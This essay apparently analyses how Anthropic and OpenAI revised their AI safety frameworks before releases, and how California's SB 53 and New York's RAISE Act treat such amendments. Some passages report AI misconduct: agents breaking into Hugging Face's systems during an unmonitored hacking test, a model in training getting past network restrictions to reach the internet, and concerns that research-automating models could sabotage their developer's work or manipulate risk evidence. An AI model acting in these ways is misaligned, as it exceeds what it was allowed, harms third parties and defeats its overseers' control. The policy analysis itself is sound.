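Version 3.4 made the threshold harder to meet in two ways. It added a second comparison, so the pace must now also be twice the fastest that Anthropic has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. Since July, the trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas in April it was enough that it "could lead" to this.

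Suppose that before AI systems gave researchers much help, capabilities on some index never rose by more than 10 points a year for long. Research then gets harder, and without AI's help the pace would fall to 6 points a year. With AI's help, the pace is 12. Under the April wording, the pace has doubled, because 12 is twice 6. Under the July wording, it must also reach 20, twice the earlier 10, so the models don't meet the threshold.

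The July wording excludes this kind of case. Anthropic wrote that people had asked whether the threshold would be crossed if overall progress were constant or slowing, but still dramatically faster than it would be without AI tools, and it decided that it would not. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement by AI, and if AI's help only offsets a slowdown from other causes, the trend may continue without accelerating.

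That reason comes from the rule's stated purpose, but it clarifies a concept and provides no new evidence about risk. The purpose may also be too narrow. In the example, half of all progress depends on AI systems, even though the overall pace is only slightly higher than before. Anthropic warns, in the industry recommendations for this threshold, that AI systems might by then do much of the research behind risk assessments and be able to manipulate the evidence. That danger depends on how much of the work the systems do, so it remains even if research has become harder for other reasons.

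The timing looks poor, because the new wording took effect a week before the date of the models that METR later thought might have crossed the threshold. But Anthropic had less to gain from this change than from version 2.2. Crossing the threshold requires outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports and can trigger the competitor commitments in Appendix A, but it doesn't forbid a release. If Anthropic was trying to stay below the threshold, it didn't succeed for long. By Zinner's account, it stated 125 days later that it had met the threshold, with the July wording still in force. Judging whether the change spared Anthropic any duties in the meantime would require knowing whether the July models met the April wording.

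A fixed baseline would have avoided some of this trouble. One of the two ways a model can meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. That bar is much higher than Anthropic's, but because it compares progress with a past year, nobody has to estimate how fast research would be going without AI tools.

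### Astra at the Critical threshold

OpenAI did not amend a demanding requirement before reaching it with Astra. If a model has Critical cybersecurity capability, version 2 of OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical.

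At the time, it seemed unlikely that a model would reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity soon. An online commentary from that period, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, described the threshold as extremely high. Astra met it less than seventeen months after OpenAI published the revised framework.

The events began in July 2026, when OpenAI agents running on a different model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, including some of Astra's.

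On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It paused only the Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements. On 18 August, it reported that some Astra training and evaluations met the requirements, but a significant number of workloads were still on hold. OpenAI restarted its large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and released it two days later. It initially limited access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers.

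OpenAI clearly didn't stop all work on Astra between 7 August and 1 September, but it has two possible defences against the charge that it broke its framework's requirement to halt development. The first is that the requirement applies to models with Critical capability, and OpenAI had not yet classified Astra that way. This defence is weak because the framework also calls for extreme caution and additional safeguards during development when a company merely forecasts that a model will reach Critical.

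The second defence is better. The framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI had written stricter requirements by 7 August and let only the work that met them continue. If those requirements amounted to a Critical standard, OpenAI followed its rule. If they were a stopgap that OpenAI was still developing, it should have halted all development of Astra. OpenAI described many of the controls in its posts but didn't say that they made up the Critical standard or when it adopted one.

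The same gap makes it hard to judge the release. OpenAI stated that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm, and it published some encouraging results. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test with bait modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, and without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets 56% of the time and Astra never did.

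These are large improvements, but version 2 contains no pass mark for a Critical model, so readers can't tell whether 91.5% is enough. OpenAI set the standard while it was testing the first model that had to meet it, which raises the same doubt as choosing a clinical trial's outcome measure midway through the trial.

OpenAI didn't change the text, so none of this fits the definition of a disguised violation by amendment. OpenAI also described the Critical threshold in September 2026 in nearly the same words as in April 2025, so it didn't raise the threshold as Astra approached. It may still have reinterpreted the text by reading "halt further development" as "halt the development that falls below our new requirements". A self-serving motive is less likely because OpenAI stopped work it could have continued and added monitoring that it estimates takes about 20% of the computing power used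 to run the monitored models.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the promised new framework by December 2026. On 18 August, it wrote that it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current one. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and said OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify these practices. So the update expected before the first Critical model, a weaker commitment than a promise, never came.

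OpenAI's rules became stricter during the autumn. On 20 September, a model in training got past network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. The Chinese news site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to release. In the same month, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI gave METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire access to internal models and systems. METR will study alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

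It is less clear who applies these rules. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, which the company disputes. Under version 2, the Safety Advisory Group is responsible for assessing whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, but OpenAI wrote in November that the group "may" review its determinations. That could be loose wording in a blog post, since the new process covers more stages than the old one, but it is worth checking when the new framework appears.

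The clause on halting development will deserve the most attention. If the new text lets OpenAI continue working on a Critical model under strict controls without first specifying a standard, it will be looser on that point, even if it is stricter elsewhere. OpenAI might have a good case for such a change, because its engineers may need to study a dangerous model to learn how to contain it, but it would still have to support that case with evidence about risk.

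### Revisions that tightened the rules

Some revisions strengthened the policy. Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the right to request an external review of a Risk Report, in addition to its power over the choice of outside reviewers, and required regular briefings for the trustees. Version 3.1 stated explicitly that Anthropic may pause in situations that Appendix A doesn't cover, but didn't require it to.

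Other revisions strengthen some requirements and weaken others. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy added a requirement that the company disclose each redaction in a public Risk Report. Its previous report already met this standard, so the rule required little change, but Anthropic can no longer drop the practice without amending the policy. The same version requires at least 200 employees to see the fully unredacted report, where previously all staff with regular clearance had to see it. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth. The security concern is reasonable, but the change leaves fewer people who could notice a misleading redaction.

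It can even be unclear whether a change loosens or tightens a framework. In May 2026, version 3.3 redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The old threshold, as Anthropic worded it in April, covered models that could *significantly help* groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, and the weapons had to be capable of far more damage than COVID-19. The new one covers models that can *substitute* for one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit, but the weapons need only be comparable to COVID-19 in their consequences.

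A model that gives experts useful help towards a weapon far worse than COVID-19 might have met the old threshold but not the new one. A model that replaces a specialist in developing a weapon about as bad as COVID-19 would meet only the new one. Anthropic said briefly that the change was an attempt to track the threat more closely. That explanation doesn't show whether it expected more or fewer of its models to qualify.

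### Coincidence, motive and frequency

These cases were chosen for their suspicious timing, so they can't show how often developers commit disguised violations. Anthropic's change log gives a fuller picture of one company, listing eight revisions in the 1,023 days between the first version and version 3.4. Going by the log's descriptions, version 2.2 only loosened the policy and version 3.2 only tightened it. Versions 2.0, 2.1 and 3.4 did both, and versions 3.1 and 3.3 mainly clarified or redefined terms. The entry for version 3.0, in which Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment, is too short to classify.

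A company that revises its framework this often will sometimes, by chance, do so just before a release. Suppose a developer releases a model every 60 days and makes eight revisions on random dates. Each revision has a chance of 8/60, or about 13%, of falling in the eight days before a release. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (52/60)⁸, or about 68%.

This doesn't explain version 2.2, because Claude Opus 4 was the first model to which the changed security standard applied. If the revision had been made on a random day of the 1,023, the chance of it falling in the eight days before that release would have been under 1%. Anthropic almost certainly revised the standard when it did because it was about to apply it. But a conscientious company would also reread a security standard before first using it, and might find a real mistake, so the timing doesn't show whether Anthropic was correcting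 the rule or getting around it.

Zhu's count of material changes, most of which weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, shows that the Anthropic and OpenAI cases are not isolated. But the count doesn't by itself show how many of the changes permitted a release that the old text would have blocked. Finding out would require matching every revision with the models in development at the time and checking which would have failed the old rule. Revision and release dates are mostly public, but developers usually hold the test results and security assessments also needed for the comparison.

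## Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a general commitment to pause training or deployment of models it could not adequately safeguard. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, it committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build them faster than it could comply with the required safety procedures. In the change log for version 2.0, it still referred to "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, contains no such general commitment.

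This revision is harder to judge than the ones Anthropic made shortly before it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had not yet reached the capability levels at which the old text would probably have forced a long pause. It also announced the change and gave its reasons. But it removed the central rule of its policy because it expected that rule to stop it before long.

### What replaced the commitment

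Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The table summarizes the two lists. SL4 is the fourth of five security levels on a scale from the research organisation RAND.

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Models that help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its current protections | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
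| Models that help expert-backed teams make novel weapons | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on early detection | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security at about SL4 |
| Models in a position to sabotage their developer's work | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the overall risk | Make a strong argument that the models won't carry out such sabotage |
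| Models that automate research | Security research, central records of AI development, alignment tests and external review | Make a strong argument that neither state-backed users nor company insiders, including the chief executive, could use the models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one themselves |

Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet its own recommendations for known weapons and for sabotage. It makes no such prediction for novel weapons or automated research, and it says it can't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. Under the old policy, falling short of the required safeguards was a reason to stop. Now Anthropic describes any gap between its practice and its recommendations in a Risk Report, and it may continue unless one of the competitor commitments in Appendix A applies.

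Anthropic also applies a different standard in its Risk Reports. It used to ask whether its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It now explains whether the remaining risks are "justified by corresponding benefits". A model that poses a large risk can pass this test if Anthropic thinks the model's benefits are larger, and the people who would suffer from a catastrophe have no say in that judgment.

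The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets non-binding goals for Anthropic's work on security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One of the first, according to Anthropic, was to develop a way of attacking its own systems that finds more weaknesses than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme do. Another was to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI systems search them for suspicious behaviour by people or other AI systems. Anthropic publicly grades its progress towards the goals.

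### The argument for withdrawal

Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gave the fullest defence of the change. He had worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of these policies, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewriting. He wrote for himself and not for the company, but his reasons overlap heavily with those in Anthropic's announcement. Together they amount to this argument:

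1. The total risk depends on every developer, so a pause by one of them may not reduce it.
2. Anthropic could not have the later safeguards ready in time without a long pause.
3. The prospect of a forced pause was distorting Anthropic's assessment of its own models.
4. An open revision now is better than an exception at the last moment.

Anthropic also defends competitor clauses with the argument about total risk, which is that careless developers set the pace if careful ones stop. Karnofsky goes further and denies that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would hold back if it could be sure that the others would. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. In the political climate of early 2026, he expected a lone pause to make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and to help its competitors recruit and raise money.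 He also thinks a company winning a race can propose a draw more credibly than one that has dropped out.

Even if Karnofsky is right about this, his argument supports a duty to pause that depends on what competitors do. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy already had something close to that in a footnote about competitors. Some critics also said that he treated the political climate as fixed, although leading developers help shape it by what they tell the public.

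The claim that the safeguards were unachievable concerns the levels above ASL-3. Anthropic had left these largely undefined, but Karnofsky reports that people generally took them to require protection against theft by state-backed programmes. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of building, within two years, models that needed this protection. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve it by then unless Anthropic paused, potentially for years, or restricted its products so severely that the effect would be similar.

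Anthropic supports this with a RAND report that describes the highest security level, SL5, as "currently not possible". But Anthropic's new recommendations for novel weapons and automated research call for roughly SL4. RAND's verdict on SL5 doesn't show that SL4 is impossible, so the claim rests mainly on Karnofsky's judgment. He may well be right, and some of Anthropic's harshest critics agree with him on this point.

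Being unable to meet a requirement isn't evidence that the requirement was wrong. A promise to wait until the safeguards are ready makes a difference only if the safeguards are late. If Anthropic withdrew the promise because it expected them to be late, it was expecting the situation the promise was meant to cover.

Version 2.2 excluded sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Karnofsky also writes that some staff had believed the company was trying to stop even sophisticated employees with authorized access from stealing the weights, and that this would have been "an unrealistic goal" in the time available. His account makes it more likely that the older wording would have delayed the release. However, he thinks Anthropic probably met the lower standard, and his post isn't a security assessment.

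### How the thresholds distorted judgment

Anthropic found its thresholds much harder to apply than it had expected. It switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk of its model helping people build weapons was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic points out that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

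A company in this position has to make a very expensive decision on ambiguous evidence. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant abilities or that its safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. GovAI, in its analysis of version 3.0, lists this problem as a justification separate from the collective-action argument. It notes that a company with an incentive not to declare that a threshold has been crossed could give a misleading picture of the risk.

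This is the strongest of Anthropic's reasons, because it comes from experience with the rule and concerns how well the rule measured danger. But the pressure existed because the company that would have had to pause also decided whether it had reached the threshold. Anthropic could instead have kept the duty to pause and given that decision to someone with nothing to lose from a pause, as Evans recommends for changes to clinical trials.

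Karnofsky would probably answer that no suitable outsider was available. He describes external review as high-stakes and experimental. A reviewer would have great credibility even if they judged Anthropic unreasonably, and Anthropic could hardly argue back in public about confidential details. Impartial reviewers are also hard to find, because many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and could become major donors to them. These are good reasons to start external review cautiously, but weaker reasons to drop the duty to pause without trying external review first.

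Karnofsky predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest about risk once doing so no longer forced it to stop. By Zinner's account, Anthropic stated in November that it had met its automated-research threshold, which didn't require a halt under the new policy. This fits Karnofsky's prediction, but METR was disputing Anthropic's assessment at the time, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it had other reasons to be frank.

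### Why Anthropic did not wait

Karnofsky also considers an alternative that many critics would have preferred, in which Anthropic drafted the new policy but kept the old one in force until it had to invoke its escape clause. He doesn't think this would obviously have been wrong, but he gives two reasons against it.

The first is that Anthropic would have had two incompatible plans. The Roadmap called for its teams to work on ambitious but achievable improvements, while the old policy would have had them work on whatever would make the risk very low, even if they had little hope of finishing. The company would have had to tell everyone emphatically that the Roadmap took priority, which would have undone much of the benefit of keeping the old policy.

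His other reason was that he doubted invoking the clause would have alarmed anyone. If Anthropic couldn't show that the danger was high, governments would do nothing, and other developers would learn that such commitments "can be scrapped as soon as they're sufficiently inconvenient". He thought a principled revision sent a better message. He also thought that the last possible moment might come fairly soon, and that the old policy was doing harm in the meantime.

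The point about two plans is reasonable, though a company can aim for one target while keeping a separate rule about when to stop. The point about signals is weaker, because competitors could draw the same cynical lesson from the revision. Using the clause in version 2.0 would have required Anthropic to point to a careless competitor and acknowledge its own part in the overall danger, while the revision required neither. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it probably couldn't have invoked the clause in February.

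Still, an early revision gives people time to respond. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thanked Anthropic for this, because he thought that if the company wasn't going to keep its promises, it was good that it told everyone in advance. Anthropic had never fully defined the safeguards above ASL-3, so it could have defined them to be easy to meet and kept its pause commitment on paper. It declined because this would have undermined the intended spirit of the policy. Such a reinterpretation would have been a disguised violation that outsiders might never have noticed.

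### Was the change permitted?

The change almost certainly followed Anthropic's rules, and there is no public evidence that the company skipped a step. The board could approve the revision after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic published version 3.0 on the day it took effect, which the procedure allowed.

Karnofsky objects to the idea that Anthropic can revise its policy at any time. He began pushing for this change in February 2025, and it took a year of hard work. But the procedure doesn't require a year. Anthropic put four more versions into effect within five months of version 3.0, though all made smaller changes. Internal resistance or the difficulty of the task slowed the change in 2025, and neither will necessarily be present next time.

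During the long preparation, Anthropic continued to describe the policy as a public commitment. It did so in version 2.2, published in May 2025, when Karnofsky had been arguing for the change for about three months. Someone who took a job at Anthropic that autumn could have read the commitment without knowing that the person leading work on the policy wanted to withdraw it. Anthropic could have warned readers that this part of the text was under review, though a company doesn't have to announce every internal debate.

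Critics also pointed to the financial interests of those involved. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and the company went on to raise $81 billion in its stock-market debut in November, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The change fails Evans's test because the people who decided on it stood to gain from the result, though this doesn't refute any of Karnofsky's arguments. The trustees, who have no financial stake, could advise against the change but not block it.

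### Did it break a promise?

The most prominent critic was Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where much of the AI safety community debates. He argued that a conditional promise to pause is not a commitment if the company can change it whenever it likes. In his view, a pause had always depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea, because if they didn't, they would rewrite the policy.

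Taken literally, Habryka's argument is the same as Hobbes's argument about the sovereign, and Cohen's reply applies here too, since the old policy bound Anthropic until the board replaced it. Habryka's better argument is about what Anthropic's staff told people.

He reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding, in contrast to vaguer remarks the company might have made about not advancing the state of the art. In one public exchange from 2023, a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would actually pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were very clear and accused the critic of not having read the text.

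Hubinger defended this in 2026 by saying that he had been talking about what the policy said, not whether Anthropic might later change it. He added that he had always expected such policies to work by turning into regulation, which by then seemed very unlikely. Habryka compared this to a website owner who is asked how likely the site is to pass private messages to third parties, and who replies that the privacy policy clearly forbids it. A week later, the owner changes the policy and sends the messages. Habryka's point was that the owner could not defend the answer by saying it had only been about the old policy.

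Hubinger is right that a text can be clear and still be open to amendment. But the critic had asked what Anthropic would do, and Hubinger's reply would have left a reader overconfident about that. Karnofsky concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was committing itself irrevocably, and writes that "Anthropic is responsible for that". He also notes that Anthropic always kept the ability to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones.

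Whether Anthropic broke a promise therefore depends partly on what people had read or been told. Anyone who studied the whole document, including the footnote about competitors, had fair warning that the commitment might not last. But if someone had asked an employee and heard that it was binding, then to that person Anthropic broke a promise in the ordinary sense, even though it followed its own procedure. Habryka describes a consistent message from staff over several years, which Anthropic seems to have done little to correct, so the company has more to answer for than it would if these had been casual remarks.

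The charge is more serious if people acted on what they heard. Several critics said people had chosen jobs because of the commitment. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but he was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what and who had made important plans because of it. He had mostly seen people cite the exchange with Hubinger.

His request for specifics is fair, although people may be reluctant to describe their career decisions in public. Habryka gave a different kind of example, recalling arguments with people who thought it was important to build advanced AI before China did. When he told them that China would steal the models, some answered that Anthropic had committed to preventing this, so it must be feasible. If he remembers this accurately, the policy influenced people's views on strategy as well as their choice of employer.

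Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since indirectly supported the claim about jobs. He wrote in November 2026 that the company had recruited thousands of candidates, and that many joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice decided their choice, so that those companies will copy it. He doesn't mention the pause commitment, but a company that uses its safety practices to win recruits from its rivals should expect some recruits to rely on the best-known one.

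### Was it wise?

Karnofsky's case for the change depends heavily on his prediction that no frontier company will pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this one. If he is right, the old commitment would have failed when it was needed, and withdrawing it removed little except a false sense of security. Without that false sense of security, regulators could see that they can't leave the problem to the companies. Karnofsky thinks this is true and counts the clearer message in favour of the change.

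However, a commitment can be useful even if it never causes a pause. Karnofsky himself believes that without something very much like the old policy, Anthropic would not have made its models as hard to misuse as it did. Researchers prioritised the classifiers that protect its models largely because the policy required robust defences. Deploying them also took cooperation from many teams with other priorities, and the policy gave those teams a common goal.

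He attributes this success to a public goal that the leadership supported, not to the threat of a halt. If he is right, a Roadmap goal should work nearly as well. He thinks a team that misses one will face embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews. He compares a Roadmap goal to a personal best, because a runner gets a faster time by trying for one than by trying for a world record. But Anthropic's staff had both the goal and the threat in 2025, so nobody can tell from that experience how well the goal would have worked alone.

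Karnofsky also wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad. He thinks it should be hard for a company to change a good policy for a bad reason, but that not every revision should be that hard. This sounds right, but somebody has to decide which reasons are good. When the company decides, a presumption against loosening is one of the few protections outsiders have. It also makes the company's promises more valuable, because people have little reason to believe a promise the company can drop without penalty.

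thezvi concluded that Anthropic has almost no meaningful commitments left about decisions to release models. That goes a little too far, since Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections against known weapons, and Appendix A can require a delay. But for the more dangerous models that the old pause commitment was mainly about, he is close to the truth.

Anthropic was probably wise to abandon the old triggers, because it had learned that it couldn't reliably tell when it had reached them. The evidence for abandoning the duty to pause is much weaker. Karnofsky says the revision was not a response to high risk from current systems or to a recent discovery that regulation was unlikely. Competition wasn't a new problem either, since METR had discussed it in 2023. So the revision was partly a correction and partly an attempt to avoid a pause that Anthropic expected its own rule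 to require.

A narrower duty might have met many of Karnofsky's objections. He accepts that a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, and has described them in a private document. He doesn't want to turn the document into a commitment, because he has very little confidence that he could state the conditions well in advance. Habryka asked him to publish it. Even without a commitment, a public version would let outsiders compare Anthropic's later decisions with what Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, had thought beforehand.

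### The Roadmap and the delays of late 2026

Anthropic soon met some of its new goals. By 2 April, it had launched its "moonshot" projects, which explore unusual ways to achieve very strong security, and had finished an internal report on how keeping more user data could improve its safeguards. It replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for running them.

Anthropic changed two other items on 5 May. It decided not to set a new goal for data retention, explaining that it was already working on a major project in that area and that a deadline wouldn't help. It also moved the target date for the first phase of the moonshot projects from 15 May to 30 September, because it had shifted the people and money to more general security improvements.

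Anthropic had said it would try not to make its goals less ambitious simply because it couldn't achieve them. It didn't break that promise if it really preferred to spend the resources elsewhere. Karnofsky had worried that the old policy led Anthropic to neglect ordinary security work, so the change of priorities may have been sensible. But ten days before the deadline, the company postponed it by 138 days. Almost any team about to miss a deadline can point to something else it was working on, so outsiders can't easily distinguish a change of priorities from a failure. At least Anthropic recorded the change and gave a reason.

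The company took bigger steps in the autumn. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that Anthropic postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. The delay let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, who found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

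Nine months after Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, it delayed a training run to work on its safeguards. A defender of version 3.0 could fairly say that the company never needed the promise, but the delay is very short compared with the one Karnofsky wanted to avoid, which might have lasted years. It also ends when Anthropic is satisfied, whereas the old commitment tied the end of a pause to required safeguards. The delay doesn't refute Karnofsky's prediction either, which was about significant slowdowns that a company undertakes because of its policy.

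Anthropic's shares were up about 10% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is weak evidence, but investors clearly didn't treat a six-week delay as a disaster.

Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones, but Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days. Reuters attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei argues that even a short wait stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

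The effect of the waiting period's length depends on how often new models arrive. Suppose a developer finishes one every 60 days. A 14-day wait would delay each model's contribution to the next, but researchers could still use the newest model for 46 of the 60 days, or 77% of the time. With a 60-day wait, each model would become available just as the next one was finished, so no model could help develop its immediate successor.

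### How easily Anthropic can drop its new rules

Anthropic's new restraints are generally easier to repeal than the commitment it withdrew. The table compares the formal obstacles to repeal, assuming the company hasn't written the wait or the delay into its policy.

| Restraint | Who can change it | What Anthropic has to publish |
|---|---|---|
| The old pause commitment | The board, in consultation with the Trust | The new text by its effective date, and an entry in the change log |
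| A Roadmap goal | Version 3.0 names nobody | The updated Roadmap, and an account of the change in a Risk Report |
| The 14-day wait | Anthropic's management | Nothing under the RSP |
| The delay until January | Anthropic's management | Nothing under the RSP |

One advantage of the wait is that it's harder to reinterpret than the old commitment. People can disagree for months about whether safeguards are adequate, but the wait is a fixed 14 days. If an employee uses a new model to improve its successor on the tenth day, the company has broken its rule. There is still some room for argument, because Anthropic decides what counts as a new frontier model and when the 14 days begin. An outsider would also need access to internal records to check whether the company had complied.

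Publicity also protects the wait somewhat, because Amodei announced a specific number and reducing it to seven days would be embarrassing. But the pause commitment was far better known, and Anthropic withdrew it anyway. Anthropic could strengthen the wait considerably by putting it in the RSP with a savings clause for models already in training.

The same essay still includes one broader statement about stopping. Amodei considers it infeasible and undesirable to stop AI development, partly because he believes AI can be built safely, but he adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The old policy required a pause when Anthropic couldn't show that its safeguards were adequate. Under Amodei's statement, Anthropic would stop only if it concluded that AI couldn't be built safely, and nobody outside the company has a role in deciding when it has done so.

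## What current law and outside oversight do about amendments

Anthropic's board can repeal its own policy but not a statute. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to follow their own frameworks. New York's RAISE Act will do the same from 1 January 2027, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the EU AI Act that cover the most capable models. How far each law limits amendments depends on whether a developer must follow its framework, whether it may loosen the framework, what notice or reasons it must give, and whether the law sets a minimum.

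### California's SB 53

*California SB 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A company that broke its own framework used to risk mainly its reputation, but a covered company that does so now violates California law and faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can seek the penalty.

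SB 53 allows developers to amend their frameworks and sometimes requires it. Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and update them as appropriate. After a material modification, a developer has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out that SB 53 doesn't define "material modification", so developers will make the first judgment about which changes need explaining. SB 53 also sets no standard for the justification, so the text doesn't rule out one such as "We wanted to release sooner".

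The law requires a framework to describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, cybersecurity and the risks of using its own models internally. It doesn't set a minimum for the protection the framework provides. A developer therefore can't delete its section on thresholds, but it can set the thresholds at whatever level it chooses.

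SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is stricter than the competitor clauses in one respect. It excludes the risk from information only if people can already find that information outside general-purpose AI models. A rival's careless release therefore doesn't reduce the risks that a framework has to address, although the developer may still write a clause that excuses it from dealing with them.

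### Thirty days to explain

Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer whose filter S is eight months late, falls under SB 53. Larkfield's published framework forbids it from releasing a model above threshold T without S.

| Day | What Larkfield does | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Its board drops the requirement for S and tells nobody outside | The new text and a justification by day 30 |
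| 1 | It releases the model without S | A report, no later than the release, that summarizes its risk assessments and the steps it took to fulfil its framework |
| 30 | It publishes the new framework and its reasons | Nothing further |

Larkfield has probably broken no law, even though for 29 days the framework on its website forbids a model that people are already using.

The Attorney General could argue that a company must comply with the framework it has published, so the release on day 1 breached the old text. This is reasonable because SB 53 imposes the duties to comply and to publish in the same sentence. But the 30-day period for publishing a modification seems to imply that a modification can exist before it is published.

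Larkfield's report on day 1 is riskier for the company. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about a developer's compliance with its framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If Larkfield reports that it has fulfilled its framework while the old text is still on its website, readers will think that S is in place. Larkfield can avoid this by mentioning the amendment in the report.

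If Larkfield had released the model on day 0 and amended the framework on day 1, it would clearly have broken the law. SB 53 therefore gives a company that wants to drop a safeguard an extra reason to amend its framework before releasing a model.

Even a clear violation might make financial sense. If the model would bring in $20 million a month, waiting eight months for S would cost Larkfield $160 million in sales, while a single violation would cost it at most $1 million. A court might find more than one violation, and a finding that Larkfield broke the law would hurt it in other ways. But $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough for SB 53 to cover.

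SB 53 could still catch some disguised violations, because it bars a developer from making materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, including in its justification for an amendment. If Larkfield writes that new evidence persuaded it to drop S, but internal messages show that the board had no such evidence and wanted to ship, the justification is probably illegal. The law would punish Larkfield only for lying about its reason, so Larkfield could have admitted without penalty that it dropped S because it wanted to ship.

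Employees could help expose such a lie. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation of the law to the Attorney General. It also protects them if they report company activities that they have reasonable cause to believe pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. This second protection applies even if the company has fully complied with its framework, whereas Anthropic's channel for reporting noncompliance doesn't clearly cover such reports. But the Attorney General can't impose a penalty under SB 53 just because an amendment is dangerous.

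### New York's two versions

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, signed an amendment that replaced most of its text, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley. The new text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies much of SB 53. Large developers must comply with their frameworks, and must publish and justify any material modification within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Larkfield's timeline would have the same result in New York as in California.

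The new text also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement. The statement only has to cover matters such as the company's name, addresses, main owners and contacts.

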